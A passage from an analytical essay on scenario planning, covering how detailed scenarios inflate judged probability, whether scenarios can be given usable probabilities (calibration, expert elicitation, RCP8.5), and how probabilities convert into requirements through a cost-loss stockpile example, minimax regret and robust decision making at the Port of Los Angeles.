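s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

so naming the parts can increase the total support but not reduce it. For example, say "the port closes" brings to mind 2 units of support and "the port stays open" brings 98, which gives a judged probability of 2%. If storm, strike, cyberattack and "other causes" each bring to mind 1 unit, the support for closure rises to 4 and the judged probability to 4/102, or about 4%. Nothing about the port has changed.

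A single detailed story resembles a pruned fault tree. It fills in one branch and leaves the others unlabelled, which makes them easy to underestimate. Listing more branches is a good remedy for that, but it doesn't remove unlikely scenarios, and it can distort comparisons between threats. If a security department lists twelve kinds of cyberattack but doesn't break floods down in the same way, cyberattacks will probably look more likely than floods. Craig Fox and Richard Birke reported a similar effect among lawyers in 2002, who gave higher probabilities to trial outcomes described in greater detail.

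### Is it really a mistake?

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have long argued that people who fail the Linda problem are interpreting it sensibly. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, people don't need the description of Linda to see which statement is more likely, so they look for a meaning that makes the description relevant. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 Munich students to rank the statements and then explain "probability" to someone with limited German. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The most common paraphrase was "possibility". When the students chose from a list of meanings, "plausibility" was also among the most popular.

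Fewer students broke the rule when Hertwig and Gigerenzer changed the question. When they first asked how typical a bank teller Linda was, which gave students a use for her description, the share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, it fell from 82% to 27%. When the question was how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, none of 20 students broke the rule.

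These samples are small, but they make it hard to argue that people simply can't follow the rule. The results are less reassuring for planning, because scenario writers are supposed to ask whether a story is plausible. If people also take "probable" to mean "plausible", a detailed story will score well on both. If that scenario then sets the requirement, whether planners miscalculated a probability or answered a different question makes little difference to the budget.

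Language doesn't explain every result either. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if their chosen sequence of colours appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which could win only if the shorter one also won. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, though the instructions never mentioned probability. The forecasters in Istanbul were choosing percentages on a scale.

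George Wolford and colleagues raised a different objection in 1990. Linda already has some occupation, so people may be judging how well each answer would explain her description instead of how probable the answer is. "Feminist bank teller" fits the description better than "bank teller", and that judgement breaks no rule of probability. This objection applies less well to scenarios about the future, where there is no result yet to explain. In 1980 Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

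The conjunction fallacy may also be less common when people aren't answering alone with nothing at stake. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave 361 students the two-statement Linda problem. Of those who worked alone without a reward for the right answer, 58% got it wrong, compared with 85% in the original experiment. A $4 reward reduced the error rate to 33%. Discussion also helped, with error rates of 26% in unpaid groups of three and 10% in paid ones. Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics.

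That conclusion goes too far for planning. The Linda problem has a right answer that one group member can explain to the others in a sentence, and the students saw both statements. A planning committee usually sees only the detailed version, and its members aren't paid for recognizing that a broader event is more likely. One easy precaution, suggested by the experiment, is to give the committee the short version alongside the long one and ask members to discuss which is more probable.

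The objections show that the size of the error depends heavily on how someone asks the question, but not that detail makes people more sceptical. Nancy Kanwisher argued in 1989 that mistakes of this kind had distorted American security priorities by favouring extreme scenarios over duller, more likely ones. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite her as an example of alarm they consider excessive, but their experiments use the Linda problem and don't test security planners.

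### Do detailed storylines make planners overconfident?

Critics of long-range energy and climate scenarios expect detailed storylines without probabilities to worsen overconfidence. Past projections of energy use and emissions have been systematically overconfident, and analysts have often tried to correct this by writing several such storylines. The critics argue that added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. Readers then consider too narrow a range of possible futures, although the storylines were meant to widen it.

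The psychology supports each part of this argument, but the Linda problem is very different from a national energy plan. Planners can be overconfident even when their scenarios contain little detail. Storytelling can't explain much of the failure of the British government's 1995 and 2000 energy scenarios, which were little more than combinations of growth rates and oil prices.

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that tests part of the argument. The experiment started from a widely used method in which planners draw a cause-and-effect diagram of the forces behind an outcome, then choose the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. Supporters of the method avoid the word "probable" because they believe it ties people to past experience. Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that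 "plausible" does the same, since people judge plausibility by what they already know. They also suspected that asking for "surprising" outcomes would stretch people's thinking further.

The study involved 264 graduates recruited online. Each participant studied two diagrams, one about COVID-19 deaths in England and one about British house prices. One diagram was simple and the other was complex, with more causes and more links between them. Participants saw the current figures, 2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244, and then gave a high and a low value for each at a date some months ahead. Depending on their group, they were asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. The table gives the average distance between the high and low values.

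| Instruction | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

People gave significantly wider ranges for "surprising" than for "plausible" or "probable", both for deaths and for house prices. The "plausible" and "probable" ranges were similar for deaths, but the "plausible" range was somewhat wider for house prices. This supports the critics' doubts about unrated scenarios, because replacing "probable" with "plausible" does little to make people consider more extreme futures.

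The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference. If detail narrows people's view of the future, the complex diagrams should have led to narrower ranges. Derbyshire and colleagues had predicted wider ones, because more causes leave more room for uncertainty, but the data supported neither expectation. This is weak evidence against the claim that detail causes overconfidence. The complex diagrams added boxes and arrows rather than the characters and motives of a story, and the answers varied enormously. The very wide average for surprising deaths with a simple diagram has a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few extreme answers probably account for much of it. Participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes on subjects outside their expertise, while groups can spend days on a real scenario exercise.

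The change of wording works without probabilities or extra detail and is easy to adopt. It guards against leaving things out, but it does not keep unlikely events from setting a requirement. Derbyshire and colleagues measured how wide the ranges were, but not how often the real figure fell inside them. A hospital that sized its wards for the most surprising number of deaths anyone could think of would be well prepared for surprises, but it might have no money left for anything else.

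### When detail filters and when it persuades

Tversky and Kahneman also asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Many gave a higher figure for the second group, because they readily associated heart attacks with age. When the questions were changed slightly, students largely avoided this error.

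| How the question was put | Students who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The drop from 65% to 31% is the most useful result here for planners. The students improved because they had to consider the added detail by itself before judging the combination. They can't have improved because they understood the word differently, since both versions used percentages. In the forecasting experiment, nobody had to estimate the chance of an invasion of Poland alone before estimating the chance of an invasion and a diplomatic break.

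Detail is therefore most likely to help planners screen out unlikely scenarios when they check each step against evidence before considering the whole. When they read the scenario from beginning to end and ask whether it is believable, detail is more likely to persuade them. So asking for longer scenarios won't help unless the way the committee reviews them also changes.

In the port scenario, a criminal group bribes an engineer, who installs malicious software. The software spreads to the cranes, the staff can't work them by hand, and the port stays closed for two weeks. The planners reviewing this scenario might ask, for each step, what evidence they have for it and whether the port could close without it.

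The bribe is only one way attackers could get in, so if it turns out to be unlikely, the planners should mark it as an example or replace it, and leave the threat in the plan. But an attack on the cranes closes the port only if the staff can't run them by hand. If the port ran its cranes by hand for a day last winter and kept most ships moving, the planners have good reason to drop closure by an attack on the cranes, whoever the attackers are and however they get in. The size of the requirement depends on the two-week figure, so that figure needs its own evidence, such as how long repairs took at other ports.

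A reader commenting on *Burdensome Details* argues that most detailed scenarios are meant to show that something *like* this will happen, and that many people need a vivid example to understand an abstract danger. On this view, a reviewer who attacks every detail misses the point. The same reader admits that some of the audience will mistake the invented details for the claim. Writers can reduce that risk by stating the event class at the top of the scenario and labelling the details that serve only as illustration, so that reviewers know which steps to test.

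Without numbers, a review of this kind can catch a scenario in which one necessary step is plainly impossible, but not one that is unlikely only because it depends on ten steps that each look fairly likely. To find that the chain has an 11% chance, planners have to estimate the probability of every step and multiply, and it is disputed whether they can make good enough estimates.

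## Can scenarios be given probabilities good enough to use?

Many scenario planners refuse to give their scenarios probabilities. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde report in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that Shell's planners avoided them in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities assume a complete list of outcomes, only one of which can happen. Nobody can write such a list for the oil market twenty years ahead, because some outcomes depend on inventions or decisions that nobody has imagined yet.

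Millett collects further objections from planners in the Shell tradition. Numbers make estimates look more precise than they are, and managers who see one scenario marked "most likely" may neglect the others. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on its probability. According to a colleague, Pierre Wack of Shell called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

Millett replies that managers don't treat unrated scenarios equally anyway. They favour the ones they find most interesting, which often reflect wishful thinking, and having to give a probability makes them explain their preference. He would use probabilities where there is enough time and money, the team is comfortable with probabilities as degrees of belief, the organisation values quantitative methods, and its managers understand the uses and limits of the numbers. These are sensible conditions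 for getting a company to accept the numbers, but none concerns whether the numbers are accurate, which a ministry about to buy hospital beds also needs to know.

Shell's objection is weaker when planners rate a single event class. A port either closes for at least two weeks next year or it doesn't, so those two outcomes cover every possibility, including closures from causes nobody has thought of. Planners need a longer list of outcomes only if they want to divide 100% among several named futures. They can still estimate too low because they overlook some causes, as the people who judged the pruned fault tree did, but they can allow for that by raising the estimate or widening its range.

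### Surprise and the weight of evidence

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed rating outcomes by surprise instead of probability. Derbyshire argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that this gives scenario planning the theory it lacks. Planners rate how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred, from zero if it seems perfectly possible to a maximum if it seems impossible. They then consider that rating together with the gain or loss at stake.

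Surprise ratings, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose a planner gives a storm a 50% chance of causing the next port closure, a strike 30% and a cyberattack 20%. If she then thinks of a fuel shortage, she has to take some probability away from the first three. With surprise ratings, she can add the fuel shortage without changing the others.

Shackle thought probability suited repeatable trials but not "crucial decisions", because these change the circumstances in which people make them. For example, a new weapon may lead an enemy to develop a countermeasure, so the buyer never faces the same choice again. Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist that there was an "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's scenarios.

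His scale helps planners consider unfamiliar outcomes, but it is a poor basis for setting requirements. A planner might be equally unsurprised by an event with a 10% chance and one with a 50% chance, although the second justifies far more spending. Planners can use both plausibility and probability, and some scholars reject the idea that the two are rivals. A team can collect scenarios by asking what is plausible and then estimate probabilities for the few that will determine the budget.

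Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde raise a subtler problem, which is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. John Maynard Keynes called this amount of evidence the weight of a judgement. In their example, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and expects a very close game. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the first.

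The weight of evidence behind a probability matters for requirements because it affects whether planners should act now or find out more. One phone call could settle Miss Julie's prediction for the third match, while further research would add little to what she knows about the first. If a 1% flood estimate rests on almost no data, it may be better to pay for a survey before deciding whether to build a flood wall.

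### What a rating has to state

A rating has to apply to a defined class of events, because the exact path a scenario describes has almost no chance of happening. A rating of 1% for "cyberattack on the port" is unusable because readers can't tell whether it covers attacks that do no damage, or whether it is per year or per decade. A better version would be "a 1% chance, with a range of 0.3% to 3%, that a closure of the container terminal lasting at least 14 days, from any cause, will begin in 2027, as judged by eight engineers who assumed the present crane controls". This gives the boundary of the class, the period, the conditions, the uncertainty and the source of the number. Changing the threshold from 14 days to two would require a new rating.

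The boundary should be the point at which the plan fails. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future* (Morgan, 2010) gives the example of a port operator building piers two metres above the water. The operator probably doesn't care whether the best estimate of sea level rise over the life of the piers is 0.3 or 0.5 metres, because the piers would be usable at either level. But they would want to know if several experts saw more than a 5% chance that sea level rise would make the piers useless.

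### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to estimate a scenario's probability is from past frequency. If a port has closed three times in 60 years, the estimate is 5% a year, but with so few events a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 15%. The record may also no longer apply if the port has since automated its cranes.

When an event is too rare for analysts to estimate its probability from past cases, they can build a risk model by estimating the probability of each step leading to it and multiplying those probabilities. They often have data on the steps, such as how often pumps fail, even if no accident has ever occurred. But errors in the estimates multiply too. If analysts give each of five steps an 80% chance when they should have given 40%, they will calculate a 33% chance of the whole chain when the true chance is about 1%.

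The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the Space Shuttle to show how to combine different kinds of evidence. Analysts imagine many thousands of launches and ask in what fraction the vehicle would be lost. Nobody knows that fraction, so they draw a curve showing how probable they consider each possible value. They base the curve on test results, flight experience, calculations and expert opinion, and update it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A narrow curve means the evidence is strong. Using curves also solves much of the tennis problem, because two estimates with the same average can have very different curves.

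When data are scarce, planners turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. A careful interviewer defines the event precisely, goes through the evidence with each expert alone, and asks for the extreme values before the middle one so that the expert doesn't stay too close to a first guess. The interviewer then asks how the answer could be wrong.

Morgan advises showing the experts' answers side by side when they disagree. In 2010, he and his colleagues were still testing their suspicion that informal discussion among authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, produced narrower ranges than separate interviews did. Some scientists distrust expert elicitation altogether. Morgan reports that one IPCC working group didn't use his team's elicitation on airborne particles because "expert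 elicitation is not science".

How experts' estimates are combined can matter as much as how they are collected. If one expert puts a disaster at 0.01% a year and another at 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.3%. A planner with a 1% cut-off would keep the disaster if they used the ordinary average but drop it if they used the geometric mean. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the interviewer can check. However, experts who do well on those questions may do worse on an unprecedented disaster.

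### Checking the estimates

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that it rains on about 70% of the days for which they say 70%. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, since one dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

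The Brier score, a common measure introduced by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, depends on both calibration and the ability to tell, say, wet days from dry ones. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For rare events, though, errors that matter to planners barely change the score. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only 0.000081 worse on average than one who says 0.1%. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens the score by over 100 times as much, although a tenfold error about a disaster could lead to a far worse plan.

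The more basic difficulty is that enough events take a long time to occur. Suppose one expert thinks a flood has a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year and another thinks 1 in 100. A century without a flood has a probability of 90% if the first expert is right and 37% if the second is. Such a century therefore favours the first estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 3,000 years without a flood.

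Planners can check a group of estimates sooner than a single one. If an agency rates 100 independent risks at 1 in 1,000 a year, about three should occur over 30 years. If 15 occur, the agency has been rating risks too low. This tests the agency's general judgement but can't show which ratings were wrong.

An estimate that is far too low can also be shown wrong quickly. In his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If management had been right, the chance of even one loss in that many flights would have been about 0.1%. The engineers' figure was rough, but it implied one or two losses, so it was good enough to plan with.

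### How accurate are forecasters?

In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin report that weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right and can adjust, are extremely well calibrated. People who forecast unique or rare events get no such feedback. Wright and Goodwin also describe the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of about 280 experts, who made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics in about 60 countries. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models, and they explained away their failures, for instance by saying the event had almost happened.

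Tetlock also reported that about 15% of the outcomes his experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway, while more than a quarter of their sure things didn't. An expert's word alone therefore isn't reason enough to trust a very low probability. But Tetlock mostly asked about fairly ordinary changes, such as whether growth would rise, fall or stay about the same, so his results don't imply that a one-in-a-thousand disaster has a 15% chance.

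Other forecasters have done much better. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them very well calibrated. The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident. Forecasting for governments can therefore produce usable probabilities, at least for questions whose answers become known within a reasonable time.

There is much less evidence that people can forecast rare catastrophes well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, about threats to humanity. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates did not move much closer. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust their estimates, but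 nobody knows how well skill at forecasting next year's elections carries over to events that have never happened.

These results support giving probabilities wide ranges more than they support abandoning them. A planner who can only put the annual probability of a flood between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 still knows that it is much more likely than a 1-in-a-million event. If the decision to build a flood wall depends on where in that range the true figure lies, the planner should say so instead of picking a number from the middle.

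### What bands and risk matrices lose

Organisations often express probabilities in words or bands to avoid false precision, but words alone work badly because people can mean different probabilities by the same phrase. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst who had worked on it, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

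Numerical bands give probability ratings a fixed meaning but discard information. If ten independent risks all fall in a band from 0.1% to 1% a year, the chance that at least one occurs could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. A risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and harm on the other, discards more because it sorts both into bands. In the example below, planners number each band and multiply a risk's two band numbers to get its score.

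| | Chance per year | Deaths | Likelihood band | Harm band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 1.1% | 110 | 3 (1% to 10%) | 3 (100 to 1,000) | 9 |
| Dam failure | 0.9% | 9,000 | 2 (0.1% to 1%) | 4 (1,000 to 10,000) | 8 |

The leak ranks higher, although the dam failure is almost as likely and would kill about 80 times as many people. Adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them suits bands that rise tenfold at each step, but here both risks would then score 6. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices can misrank risks in this way, and that the problem is worst when the more harmful risks are also the less frequent ones, as is common in disaster planning.

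Bands are still useful for sorting a long list quickly, especially when the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten. The planners could have avoided the mistake by keeping the estimates beside the bands and comparing the estimates before setting a requirement.

### Should emissions scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the IPCC published a set of greenhouse gas scenarios whose authors stated no preference among them. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had urged the authors to include subjective probabilities. In a 2001 article that Morgan quotes, he argued that policy analysts needed these to judge how serious the projected impacts were, and would otherwise have to work out implicit probabilities for themselves.

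Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that probabilities in natural science come from repeated observations, while history happens only once. A future society results from a long series of choices, each dependent on earlier ones, so analysts can't combine population, growth and technology at will. They feared that expert opinion stated as probabilities would be mistaken for knowledge and would hide the real uncertainty.

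They were right that nobody can calibrate forecasts of society in 2100. The point about linked choices is a weaker objection, because analysts can estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Leaving out probabilities also doesn't solve the problem Schneider identified, as the later history of one scenario showed.

### How RCP8.5 became a default

RCP8.5 is the highest of the four emissions pathways that climate modellers adopted in the early 2010s. It assumes that there is no climate policy, coal use increases fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. Its developers, who worked outside the IPCC, meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that this pathway would lead to 4.3°C of warming by late in the century.

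The 90th percentile describes a share of the sampled scenarios, which isn't a probability. Even someone who read it as a 10% chance of emissions at least that high would have had to multiply that 10% by the chance that there would be no climate policy. If that chance had been 50%, the result would have been 5%.

Many researchers nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the likely result of doing nothing. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who developed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that criticism of the label was reasonable. In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Pielke (2026) quotes two senior American scientists who were still calling it "100% accurate" in 2021.

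Without a probability for RCP8.5, many readers treated an extreme case as the expected one. This supports Schneider's argument, though a number might not have prevented the mistake, because users also lost sight of the developers' explanation of where RCP8.5 stood among other scenarios. A probability rating from 2011 would also have needed revision. Emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and were roughly following RCP8.5, but over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium pathway.

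Defenders of high-emissions scenarios say these scenarios reveal dangers that appear only with strong warming. Warming may also release more carbon from natural sources than modelers assume, so lower human emissions could still produce a very hot climate. Both are good reasons to study an extreme scenario, but they don't justify presenting it as the most likely future.

In May 2025 a White House order listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, among examples of misleading science. In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next round of climate modelling dropped emissions that high. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call the emission levels in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends.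 The following month President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were wrong, but the IPCC had not said so and had not designed the scenarios.

Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, welcomes the change but doesn't accept that policy or cheap renewables made the scenario implausible. Hausfather and colleagues partly agree. They say that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but that a doubling was possible and the world is no longer heading for one. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so an implausible one has a negligible likelihood but can still be possible. Pielke therefore goes too far when he says that implausible scenarios describe "impossible futures".

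That definition is a probability cut-off without a number. The team sets its new top scenario "as high as plausible" but gives no scenario a probability, because the available methods involve judgements that researchers don't widely share. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, published by the American think tank AEI, objects that without a formal assessment nobody can tell how the team identified the highest plausible case. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is subjective. They expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle, and leave the probabilities to later research.

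Readers could easily repeat Schneider's implicit estimates. Three of the seven new scenarios have low emissions, so anyone who treated all seven as equally likely would give low emissions a 43% chance, only because the team chose to study three such cases. In May 2026, *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance*, a study of soil subsidence, still used RCP8.5 as the upper end of a "plausible" range.

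Dropping the pathway doesn't remove the danger of extreme warming. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that the new medium scenario, which continues current policies, leads to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with about a 2% chance of reaching 4°C. For the new high scenario, they estimate 2.5°C to 4.4°C. These figures are based on preliminary versions of the scenarios. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, reports that the final high scenario, published in July, has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5.

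Suppose the world has a 90% chance of following the medium scenario and a 10% chance of following the high one, and that the high one has a 10% chance of reaching 4°C, compared with 2% for the medium one. The total chance of 4°C is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the medium scenario. A port operator whose piers would fail in a 4°C world should therefore estimate the chance of 4°C across all the emissions scenarios instead of just dropping the highest one.

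## What does weighting by probability do to a requirement?

Planners who have a probability for each scenario still need a way to turn those probabilities into a single requirement. Providing for the most likely case, the average or the worst ignores both the cost of protection and the harm a shortage would do.

Suppose a health ministry has to decide how many courses of a drug to hold for the coming year. Each course costs $10 to hold, used or not. Each patient who needs a course and can't get one costs the country $500 in illness, lost work and deaths. The ministry has four scenarios.

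| Courses needed | Probability | Chance of needing at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 million | 15% | 20% |
| 4 million | 4% | 5% |
| 20 million | 1% | 1% |

### Buying one course at a time

The ministry can consider each extra course separately. A course costs $10 for certain and saves $500 if a patient turns out to need it. With c for the cost and L for the loss, the course is worth holding if

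P(a patient needs it) × L > c, or P(a patient needs it) > c/L.

Here c/L is 10/500, or 2%. The ministry has a 20% chance of needing each course in the first million, so each saves $100 on average. For the next three million, the chance is 5% and the average saving is $25. For the last 16 million, the chance is 1% and the average saving is $5, which is less than the $10 each course costs. The ministry should therefore hold 4 million courses.

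| Basis for the stock | Courses held | Cost of holding | Expected loss from shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest case | 0 | $0 | $255 million | $255 million |
| Average need | 0.51 million | $5 million | $204 million | $209 million |
| Cost-loss rule | 4 million | $40 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| Worst case | 20 million | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |

The average need is 0.15 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.51 million courses. No scenario requires that amount, so a ministry that stocked it would have too many courses in a quiet year and too few in any outbreak. Even stocking for the worst case would do slightly better, because a shortage is much more expensive than a surplus.

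Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy. The National Academies recommend similar calculations for the Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of medical supplies, based on demand, delivery times and the costs of ordering and holding stock.

Planners can read a requirement off Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve once they have an acceptable chance of running short, which the cost-loss rule provides. This method still works when scenarios are split, whereas a screening cut-off can fail. Suppose the writers replace the 4-million case with three equally likely versions that need 3.5, 4 and 4.5 million courses. Each has a chance of about 1.3%, so a 2% cut-off would drop all three along with the 20-million case, and the requirement would fall to 1 million. The chance of needing at least 4.5 million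 is still 2.3%, so the requirement under the cost-loss rule is 4.5 million.

### How easily the answer changes

If the experts raise the chance of the worst case from 1% to 3%, and lower the chance of no outbreak to 78%, the last 16 million courses all pass the 2% test and the requirement rises from 4 million to 20 million. It also rises if the probabilities stay the same but each unmet need costs $2,000, because the test's threshold then falls to 0.5%.

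Probability ratings therefore don't always remove unlikely events from a plan. On these figures, with a 3% chance of the worst case, the ministry would be right to buy 16 million courses even though it had a 97% chance of not using them that year.

The average cost of a mistake is more modest than this jump suggests, even though experts often can't tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. If the ministry holds 4 million courses and the true chance is 3%, its expected cost is $280 million, compared with $200 million for 20 million courses. If it holds 20 million and the true chance is 1%, it pays $200 million, compared with an expected $120 million for 4 million courses. Either mistake adds $80 million to the expected cost, and this amount shrinks as the true chance approaches 2%. At exactly 2%, the two stocks have the same expected cost, although the smaller one would leave 16 million people untreated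 in the worst case.

The other probabilities matter much less. The ministry should hold 4 million whether the chance of the 1-million case is 5% or 30%, with the difference taken from the zero case. The same is true for any chance of the 4-million case above 1%. The experts should therefore spend their time on the worst case.

The $500 deserves as much scrutiny as the probabilities, because it depends on how the ministry values a life and may differ between outbreaks. If overwhelmed hospitals raised the loss per untreated patient to $2,000 in the worst case, the ministry should hold 20 million courses, even if the loss stayed at $500 in smaller outbreaks.

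Costs and probabilities must also cover the same period. If the four probabilities applied to a decade and the $10 to a single year, holding a course for the decade would cost $100 and the probability threshold would rise to 20%. The first million courses would then just break even.

### Minimax regret

Some planners distrust the probabilities too much to use them. They can instead use minimax regret, a rule without probabilities that is usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is how much more a choice costs in a given scenario than the best choice for that scenario would have. If the ministry holds 4 million courses and needs 20 million, it pays $40 million for the stock and loses $8 billion on untreated patients. Holding 20 million would have cost $200 million, so the regret is $7.84 billion. The table gives every regret in millions of dollars.

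| Courses held | None needed | 1 million needed | 4 million needed | 20 million needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 490 | 1,960 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| 1 million | 10 | 0 | 1,470 | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| 4 million | 40 | 30 | 0 | 7,840 | 7,840 |
| 20 million | 200 | 190 | 160 | 0 | 200 |

Under the rule, the ministry picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Of these four, that is 20 million courses. If the ministry could hold any number, it would choose 19.6 million, because its regret would then be $196 million after either a quiet year or the worst case.

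Minimax regret differs from planning for the worst case because it also counts wasted spending. If each unmet need cost only $20, a ministry using minimax regret would choose 4 million courses, while one minimizing its highest possible bill would still choose 20 million.

Minimax regret produces the same requirement whether the worst case has a 1% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Anyone could raise the requirement to 100 million courses by adding a scenario in which 100 million people needed the drug, however unlikely that was. The rule is therefore safest where the cases have a natural limit, such as the number of people living in a town.

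### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, considers the most doubtful probabilities last. Planners test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of conditions and look for those in which it fails. They then work out how probable those conditions would have to be to justify a different plan, and check whether the evidence supports a probability that high. In the stockpile example, holding 4 million courses fails when 20 million people need treatment, and the ministry should buy more only if the chance of that is above 2%. Experts who disagreed about whether the chance was 0.1% or 1% could still agree to hold 4 million courses, because both figures are below 2%.

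*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles. The port's container terminals stand about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, with high-voltage cables underneath at 2.8 metres. The port had to decide whether to protect a terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next upgrade. Protection would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade, but without it, frequent flooding might force the port to rebuild the terminal early.

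The calculation compares the 1% with the value lost in an early rebuild. If flooding forced the port to replace a 60-year terminal after 30 years, it would lose half the terminal's value. Discounted at 5% a year, that loss has a present value of about 11% of the upgrade cost. If the flooding came after 50 years, the present value would be only 1.4%.

The team used probabilities for ordinary sea-level rise, which past measurements constrain fairly well. They treated five other quantities as too uncertain for probabilities: when melting ice might suddenly speed up the rise, by how much, how far storm surges might grow, how long the terminal would last, and how much flooding the port would tolerate. They ran 500 combinations of the five, spread across their possible ranges. Protection paid for itself in 173 of them, and in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost.

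A computer search then looked for what the 173 cases had in common. It found three conditions:

- The sea rises quickly and soon, reaching about two metres by 2100.
- The terminal lasts more than 50 years.
- The spread of hourly sea levels around the yearly average grows by at least 3%.

Of the 500 cases, 113 met all three conditions, and protection was worth its cost in 109 of them. Sriver and colleagues calculated that the port should pay for protection only if the probability of meeting all three conditions was at least 7%.

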